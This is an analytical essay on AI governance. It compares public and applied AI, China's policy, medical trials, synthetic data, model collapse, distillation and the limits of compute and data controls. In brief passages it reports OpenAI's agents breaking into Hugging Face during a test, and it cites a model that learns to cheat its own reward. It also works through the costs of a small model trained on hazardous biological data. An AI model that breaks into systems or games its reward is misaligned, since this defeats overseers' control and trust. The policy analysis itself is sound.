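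Public AI, like public data, is easiest to justify where companies have little reason to invest, such as in the smaller languages among the 1,000 or more in Apertus's training text. A public rival to the best commercial chatbot is much harder to justify because it would cost billions and might be out of date within months.

A government that owns its country's leading model could control its answers to political questions. Publishing the data, code and charter would make such interference easier to detect, which is a good reason for public models to be more open than private ones. Governments could also require anyone who trains on subsidised computers to publish the results, with exceptions for dangerous abilities. Companies would probably resist that condition in a gigafactory they had largely paid for, but a government could impose it in a fully public facility.

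## Applied problems in place of general intelligence

Governments can also pay for the solution to a problem, whatever kind of model provides it. A health service could promise to pay for any system that finds more breast cancers without raising more false alarms. That system might be a chatbot with trillions of parameters or a small program that only reads X-rays. Supporters of this approach want governments and researchers to aim at defined problems and stop treating AGI as the goal, but for different reasons, some of which conflict.

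### AGI as a research goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI is a poor target whether or not anyone can build it. People who use the term assume they share a goal, but they disagree about what it means. "Generality" alone has at least eight meanings in machine learning, from handling many kinds of task to coping with unfamiliar data, and most papers don't say which they intend. This weakens the science, because experiments can't refute a claim that isn't stated precisely. It also lets developers put off deciding what a system is for, which the paper calls "generality debt", after the debt that programmers build up by postponing repairs.

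The paper's other criticisms are about who chooses the goal. Defining AGI by economic value presents a political choice as a technical one. Researchers chase top benchmark scores for prestige and money, but these scores are often a poor guide to how a system performs in real use. The cost of computing excludes universities and many of the people whom the systems will affect. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals instead of one general goal, and spreading computing power more evenly among them.

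The complaint about vagueness is convincing, but an organisation with a vague ambition can still do precise work, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold. The paper also cites the decades in which researchers neglected deep learning as a warning against settling on one approach too early. The warning is fair, but the history also partly supports the opposing view, because deep learning is the kind of general method that Sutton defended in *The Bitter Lesson*.

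Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of these problems. But they object that people tend to want AGI as a goal because it would unify the field, and unifying the field is hard to combine with pursuing many goals at once. If researchers must have one overarching aim, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is more directly about human welfare than AGI is but no more specific.

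### Adoption as the slow step

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) focus more on what happens to researchers' results than on what researchers aim for. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies, rather than to a new species. They separate invention, innovation and diffusion. In Narayanan's slides on the paper, large language models are an invention, a code editor built on one is an innovation, and diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps.

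Each stage moves at its own pace, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators change slowly. They also think exam scores predict economic impact poorly. If they are right, a government would gain more by helping hospitals use existing models well than by paying for a larger model. Their companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warns that readers who accepted the thesis after GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it, since it does not require models to stop improving.

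Biology fits this account. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reports that AI had brought major gains more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics, because progress in biology depends on laboratory work. Software fits the account less well, because programmers, the source of much of the AI industry's growth, can adopt a tool in an afternoon and test its output immediately.

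AI research is the most important possible exception. A laboratory needs no regulator's permission to let agents write its code, so the usual limits on adoption are weakest there. If those agents speed up the invention of better models, AI could become far more capable before most hospitals have adopted today's models. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, so they give this possibility less weight than the laboratories do. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it is not evidence against its argument.

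Even if the thesis is right, the argument does not extend to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes or lost jobs, as a review on the legal website Jotwell points out.

### Fitness for a particular use

*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) builds on Gupta and colleagues' argument about data and compares AI models to vehicles. A large Ford pickup is heavier and more powerful than a small Fiat, but an experienced driver taking the Ford down a city street at 10 miles an hour is less dangerous than a teenager driving the Fiat at 90. In the same way, a small model in a sensitive job may do more harm than a large one that stays in a laboratory.

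Data-centred policy would base judgements of a model's fitness for a job largely on its training data. A model that learned mostly from English-language medical literature from North American hospitals may do badly with records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa, and further training may not fully correct this. Developers would disclose which fields their data covers, where it came from, how old it is, and how the model scores on measures of bias. An industry body or a government agency would then rate the model for particular uses, much as video games are rated for age groups. The amount of compute used could still trigger closer scrutiny.

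Such a rating would suit a program that reads scans but would work much less well for a general chatbot, because its developer would have to rate thousands of uses and could not control which one a customer chose. A model can also be dangerous before it has any customers, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

The car comparison supports Frazier and Reddie's argument less than they want, because most countries require a special licence for heavy lorries as well as setting speed limits for everyone. The EU's AI Act, which they criticise for using compute as a proxy for risk, also has rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, that apply to models of any size.

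### Tools instead of general agents

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues for building applied systems because AGI would be dangerous. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, describes AGI as combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A driverless car is autonomous and intelligent but not general. AlphaFold is intelligent but neither autonomous nor general, and GPT-4 was intelligent and general but had little autonomy. Aguirre would encourage systems with one or two of these properties and, at least for a while, prevent anyone from building systems with all three. The Future of Life Institute's *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements* adds that people should keep meaningful control of the tools, with the help of legal liability and limits on access.

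However, autonomy is fairly easy to add to a model that already has the other two properties. Developers turned chatbots into agents through further training and software that lets a model take one step after another. Anyone can try the same with an open-weight model. This is one reason Aguirre proposes a cap on training compute, so this version of Tool AI depends on compute governance. Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't expect superintelligence, would see little need for the cap.

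A narrow system can still be unsafe. A model that designs proteins has no autonomy, but a person could use it to cause harm.

### China's AI Plus programme

China has made applying AI a national policy. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council (2025), told every ministry and province to promote AI in six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and international cooperation. The measures range from crop breeding and farm drones to assisted diagnosis and public tenders. The government also plans pilot bases where industries can test applications and encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source work.

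The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The document doesn't define the rate, and it counts phones, cars and household appliances as smart devices. China could therefore meet the targets by selling new phones, without improving how any hospital or factory works.

A later Chinese plan for manufacturing is somewhat more concrete. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes a target of 1,000 benchmark enterprises. It also calls for the deep application of three to five general-purpose models in manufacturing, alongside specialised models for every sector, so China's planners evidently don't think they have to choose between general and specialised AI.

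China's focus on application is compatible with an interest in AGI. The State Council's sections on the six fields, models and computing don't mention AGI, but they support new model architectures and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which a laboratory pursuing AGI would also want. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Chinese companies have been less ambiguous. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence was the ultimate goal. China's government therefore puts more public emphasis on application than the American laboratories do, while some of its largest companies pursue the same goal as those laboratories.

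### A trial and a simulation

Some of the best evidence for applied AI comes from a trial of breast-cancer screening in Sweden, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, a program scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most scans and two read those with the highest risk. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, without raising more false alarms. Interim results had shown that the program also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

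Those percentages are shares of all the cancers that came to light at screening or before the next one was due. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Since the two groups were about the same size, the figures imply the following numbers for every 100 such cancers in the ordinary group:

| | Found at screening | Diagnosed between screenings |
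|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 282 | 100 |
| Screening with AI | 363 | 88 |

With AI, radiologists found 81 more cancers at screening, but only 12 fewer were found afterwards. Many of the other 69 would presumably have turned up at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm. The trial is strong evidence that the program helps radiologists find more cancers with less work, but it doesn't show how many lives that saves. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption, because the researchers began enrolling women in 2021.

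Microsoft's evidence for its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, looks more dramatic. The system uses AI models as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and weigh the value of each further test against its cost. Microsoft tried it on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, releasing information only when the system asked a question or ordered a test. It diagnosed 83% of them correctly. The South Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

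These were simulated cases, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) stresses that the study did not establish any effect on patients. The physicians were also generalists, whereas a real hospital would send such cases to specialists or a team. The emergency cases are better evidence about everyday work, but a doctor would normally be able to see and examine those patients. Microsoft is now working with a Boston hospital on a study with real patients. Although MAI-DxO is the more impressive technology, a health service has much better grounds for buying the Swedish screening program until that study has results.

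### General models enter a specialist field

Paying for specialised tools makes less sense if general models can soon do the same work. Protein design is a good test because specialised models have dominated it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models could design new proteins using only reasoning and code.

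In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, each meant to attach to one of five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped to choose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model from the University of Washington. The comparison is rough because success depends heavily on the target. oaoage's Japanese summary, *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists 18 successes for one target and only one for another.

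A second experiment had much higher success rates. GPT-6 models redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 70% of the 182 new versions attached to the target. This task was easier because the models began with antibodies that already worked.

OpenAI's models did best in tests on a computer:

| Task | OpenAI's result | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed part | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
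| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting a small molecule to a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The 43.7% came from an internal research model. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion at designing protein structures. OpenAI also acknowledged that its models may have memorised some of the test material and are weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence.

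RFdiffusion is also no longer the best specialised model. In October, its developers published RFdiffusion3, which places individual atoms. *生成式AI能从原子层面设计蛋白质* (张, 2026) reports that it beat RFdiffusion2 on 37 of 41 enzyme design problems and was about ten times as fast. General models are catching up with specialised ones, but specialised models are improving too, and for now the two work best together. A funder who doesn't want to guess which kind will do better can pay for what both need, such as open data and laboratory tests.

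Researchers who choose applied problems still need chips, because specialised models also benefit from compute. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes an earlier model built for proteins, which improved predictably as its size and training data grew. Stiffler (2026) reports in *UW protein institute led by Nobel winner unveils its first AI model* that David Baker, who directs the University of Washington's protein institute, called a computing grant from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive "transformational".

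### Who gets the money

Some supporters of applied AI hope that it will draw money and talent away from the race to AGI. In the short run, it can also draw away chips, because when data centres are full, chips used to process hospital records are unavailable for training frontier models. Over a few years, though, the effect may well reverse, because a hospital that pays to use Claude to summarise its records helps Anthropic buy more chips and develop its next model. Anthropic's spending on compute in the second quarter of 2026 was equal to 48% of its revenue.

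The effect therefore depends on the supplier. Money paid to a small company that makes screening software contributes very little to frontier training. Money spent on MAI-DxO goes to Microsoft, which is one of the largest investors in data centres and titled its announcement of the system *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

A government that pays only for results cannot decide in advance which kind of company will benefit. The developer of a general model may often be the lowest bidder, because it can spread the cost of training over millions of customers. If the government also wants to slow the race, it will have to favour specialised suppliers even when they charge more, or limit frontier training directly.

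## The two approaches compared on hard cases

Controls on data or chips work only if a laboratory cannot make up for a shortage of one with the other. Laboratories can do this to a limited extent, by using chips to generate data or by using good data to reduce the number of chips they need, and the limits matter more each year. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, while web text grows by 3%.

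### Stretching a fixed amount of text

Kim and colleagues studied how to train language models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. The usual approach, repeating the text and enlarging the model, soon failed because the models memorised the text and got worse at predicting anything else. The researchers got better results by penalising large parameter values about 30 times as heavily as usual, which discourages memorising, and by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimate that the usual approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best this method could do with unlimited compute.

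If compute quadruples each year and developers divide it as Hoffmann's team advised, the ideal amount of text doubles each year, so a fivefold saving covers only a little over two years of growth. Kim and colleagues project that the saving would persist with larger collections, but this is a long extrapolation because the experiment used less than a millionth of the estimated stock of public text.

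A laboratory can also increase its supply of training text by having models write synthetic text. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of related documents in a fixed collection, such as a research paper and a program based on it. They trained a model to write one document of a pair from the other, then used it to produce a large new collection. This process added no new facts, but the extra text gave a model with 3 billion parameters about 43% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have brought. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports 58% for a model twice that size.

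Some kinds of synthetic text are much more useful for training than others. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models on ordinary web pages, web pages rephrased by another model, and textbook chapters written from scratch by a model. Rephrased pages alone were no better than ordinary ones. With a large data budget, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary pages reached the same error five to ten times as fast as ordinary pages alone. Textbook chapters alone did notably worse than web pages. Synthetic text also looked less useful for larger models, which would be a problem for frontier laboratories, though the largest model in the study had only 3 billion parameters.

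Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) went furthest in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, training on no human data. One model wrote small programs, and another learned to predict their output. The first earned rewards for programs that built on what the second was learning. The second model's predictions of real text, music and images improved smoothly as compute grew. Beam has about 20,000 times as many parameters as the largest model they tried, so the result may not carry over. They also accept that no amount of compute removes the need to get facts about the world from the world itself. For example, a model cannot work out from first principles which patients in Tallinn reacted badly to a drug.

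### Answers that a program can check

Synthetic data works best when a program can tell good output from bad. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that if a developer can check a model's final answer, nobody has to show the model how to reach it. A laboratory can use a lot of compute on each answer, keep the best ones, and train the next model to produce them directly. Genewein and colleagues compare this process to AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and think the shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it.

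Rodchenko, Noy and Scherrer (2025), in *Not Every AI Problem is a Data Problem*, agree that synthetic data can work for mathematics and programming, but doubt that it can replace data from people and sensors in most other fields, because so much of the real world is hard to simulate. They doubt that more data of any kind would help much with some problems, such as misinformation, which changes so quickly that old examples are a poor guide to new ones. They also attribute unreliable reasoning mainly to how models are built and trained. Models have since become far better at reasoning. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts at checkable problems, so new training methods and self-generated data both contributed.

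Even with good checks, a system that trains on its own output can stop improving. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) describes one such system, which turns plain-language requests into spreadsheet formulas. Over successive rounds, syntax errors in the output it trained on fell from 4.6% to 1.8%. Accuracy on a separate test rose from 63.4% to 69.1% in four rounds and then stayed at about 69%.

Without an outside check, the results are worse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied models that grade themselves, for instance by treating their most frequent answer as correct. Every such method improved the models at first and then made them worse, because the training only strengthens preferences the model already has. For example, if a model gets a question right in 40% of tries and gives the same wrong answer in the other 60%, self-grading will teach it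 to give the wrong answer nearly every time. In early tests, models kept improving under a method that used the fact that checking an answer can be easier than finding it.

### Model collapse

Generated text also ends up on the web, where developers collect it whether they want it or not. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) define model collapse as degeneration across successive models, each trained on data polluted by earlier ones. Rare content disappears from the output first, and later the output loses most of its variety. They trained a small language model on encyclopedia text, then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance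 fell only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained small language models on children's stories and found that error rose when text from each generation of models replaced the earlier data, but not when they added it to that data. An image generator still got slowly worse even when they kept the old data.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, November 2026) gives a proof that fits both results, using a simple statistical model that cannot distinguish real samples from generated ones. In this setting, any fixed share of real data in each new batch prevents collapse, however small, but learning slows once more than half of the batch is generated. Halving the squared error in the estimated average takes twice as much data if everything is real and about 32 times as much if 90% of each batch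 is generated.

Other papers are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) considers recovery from collapse nearly impossible. The 0.1% figure is hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' experiments, in which a third of the text was synthetic and training sped up. But they tested only one generation of training, and they saw signs of collapse with the textbook mixtures. Developers who keep their old archives and check what they add face little risk at present, while newcomers who have to start from today's web face more.

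### Distillation

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which can reduce the compute the student needs. Kim and colleagues distilled a group of eight models into a single model an eighth of the group's size and kept 83% of the benefit of averaging the eight models' outputs. But someone must first train the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that distillation beats ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to an amount of compute or text that depends on the student's size. Distillation therefore helps developers who are behind more than those in the lead.

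That is why American companies complain about distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and called distillation the core of their AI development strategy. The agencies say it let the companies develop AI much faster and at lower cost.

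The agencies refer to billions of tokens. Even 100 billion would be less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3, so distillation is very unlikely to have replaced pretraining. It could still have replaced much of the expensive training that follows, where a small amount of excellent data has a large effect. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

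### A small model trained on hazardous data

Suppose a group trains a model with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of dangerous biological data:

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁹) = 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

One H100 could do this in about 70 days, for roughly $9,000 in rent. The total compute is less than a fifth of the level at which even the strictest treaty proposal would begin monitoring, so officials who track compute would not detect the project.

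An official who monitors data has a better chance if the group has to get its data from someone else. A vendor could check the buyer's identity, and a laboratory could refuse to share its results. Rules that require developers to filter their training data would not help, because the group wants the hazardous material and would ignore them.

Neither official is well placed to stop the group if the data is already public. The group then needn't train a model from scratch, since Maiwald and colleagues spent under $100 to restore an ability that data filtering had removed from a protein model. The remaining barriers are outside AI policy. Someone still has to turn a design into a physical organism, and the companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious requests.

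### Thousands of copies of one model

A thousand copies of Beam count the same as one under a training threshold, because running copies adds nothing to the training total. Rules about chips work better, because a thousand copies at eight chips each need 8,000 chips. If those were H100s, they would draw about 8 megawatts, which is in the range the satellite study did not test. The copies also don't need fast connections to each other, so the operator could spread them over ten buildings that look like ordinary offices. A cloud provider would notice one customer renting 8,000 chips, but might not know why.

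An inspector learns just as little from the training data, since every copy was trained on the same text. Gupta and colleagues define data broadly enough to also cover the documents that the copies read while working. But when agents cooperate for days, much of what they read is their own notes and messages to each other, which nobody can list in advance.

The risk here depends on what the group of agents does. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using a model whose training compute and training data would have been the same if it had been used only for harmless work. A rule for this case would have to apply to large deployments, for example by requiring operators to keep logs and be able to stop all the copies at once. It is also unclear how much danger comes from the number of agents alone. Genewein and colleagues think that today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel,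 and leave open whether identical copies can gain anything more by working together. Adding copies would not remove a blind spot that they all share.

### A country with many records and few chips

A country with health records for 10 million people, averaging 5,000 tokens each, would have 50 billion tokens of data. Training an existing open model with 8 billion parameters on all of it would take 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about six days on 16 H100s. A chip shortage therefore wouldn't stop the country from building a useful medical model, although serving every hospital would take more hardware.

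A minister focused on compute will see the country as far behind and may be tempted to trade the patient records for access to a foreign company's data centre. A minister focused on data will see that the records put the country in a strong bargaining position, and would rather keep them at home and have developers bring their models there. The second minister has the better case, because a foreign laboratory cannot generate true facts about these patients, however many chips it owns.

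The seller's position is weaker than it looks, though, because several other countries also have good records and a foreign laboratory may need only one country's records. Methods like Kim and colleagues' weaken it further, since a buyer who can learn five times as much from each record needs fewer of them. Both ministers may also overlook the slowest part of the work, which is testing whether patients do better when doctors use the model. The Swedish screening trial took more than four years to report in full.

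### A laboratory whose models write their own training material

Regulators applying compute rules would know about this laboratory's chips but could fail to count most of the computation run on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. Suppose the laboratory generates 100 attempts at each problem, keeps only the best, and trains a new model of the same size on it. For each token it keeps, it uses 200 operations per parameter on generation and 6 on training, so generation takes 97% of the compute. The European total includes generation, but the American state totals probably exclude it unless it happens during reinforcement learning.

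An auditor inspecting the data will find trillions of tokens with no human author, no licence and no web page to trace. Searching for canary tokens is nearly useless because the text is new. A developer could faithfully remove virology from its original collection and then have a capable model work some of it out again.

Both kinds of official would learn more by examining the filter that decides which material gets into training. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites one finding that this filter matters more for stability than the design of the reward, and another that long runs stall because the model that writes the problems learns to cheat its own reward. A bad filter could ruin the model, while an effective one that selected for hacking skill would produce a dangerous model from harmless-looking exercises. Regulators could ask developers to disclose the problems, graders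 and pass rates, which would take up far less space than the data.

### Whether a shift to data would end the race

A supporter of data-centred policy could hope that it would end the race for chips as well as improve datasets. Laboratories would have no reason to keep racing if extra compute now brings little advantage, everyone shares the best data, and firms follow the incentives that governments set.

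The first premise would be nearly true if the supply of human text were fixed and laboratories could only train one large model. Kim and colleagues found that, with 200 million tokens, error falls towards a floor of 3.43 as the model grows. By their formula, a model with 300 million parameters is 0.17 above the floor and one with 1.4 billion is only 0.035 above, so a laboratory would soon gain little from buying more chips. But averaging several models lowered the floor to 3.27, and real laboratories can also use chips to make new training material. Beam was still improving when Reflection stopped adding compute for reinforcement learning, and 10,000 agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem in less than four days. If anything, a shortage of human data makes chips more valuable in fields where a program can check the answers. The premise is more plausible for misinformation or rare diseases.

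Sharing data removes one advantage but leaves the others. Every team that competed with AlphaFold had the same protein archive. When rivals have the same data, the one with better methods or more compute wins, so sharing could even intensify competition for chips. Some good data would also remain private. An exclusive licence to the drug companies' secret protein structures would give one laboratory data its rivals couldn't buy. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of genuine human interaction with AI to become more valuable as generated text spreads, and the companies with the most users hold most of those records.

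AI firms can also compete for paid expertise. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which hires people to write and grade training material. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. That looks very much like a race for data. Firms in a prisoner's dilemma over chips would face the same one over experts or hospital records, since each would still gain by outbidding the others.

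The incentives would also have to be very large. Britain has committed a little over £100 million to its National Data Library, which is less than the four largest cloud and internet companies together invested every two hours in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic has to pay its compute bills whatever governments do about data. Subsidies on the British scale can attract universities and small firms, but a government that wanted the largest laboratories to change their approach would have to tax or limit their current work.

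Shared data could still make the race somewhat less dangerous. A country with good public data for its own language and hospitals loses less if a foreign company builds the best general model. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams take fewer risks to win when losing matters less to them.
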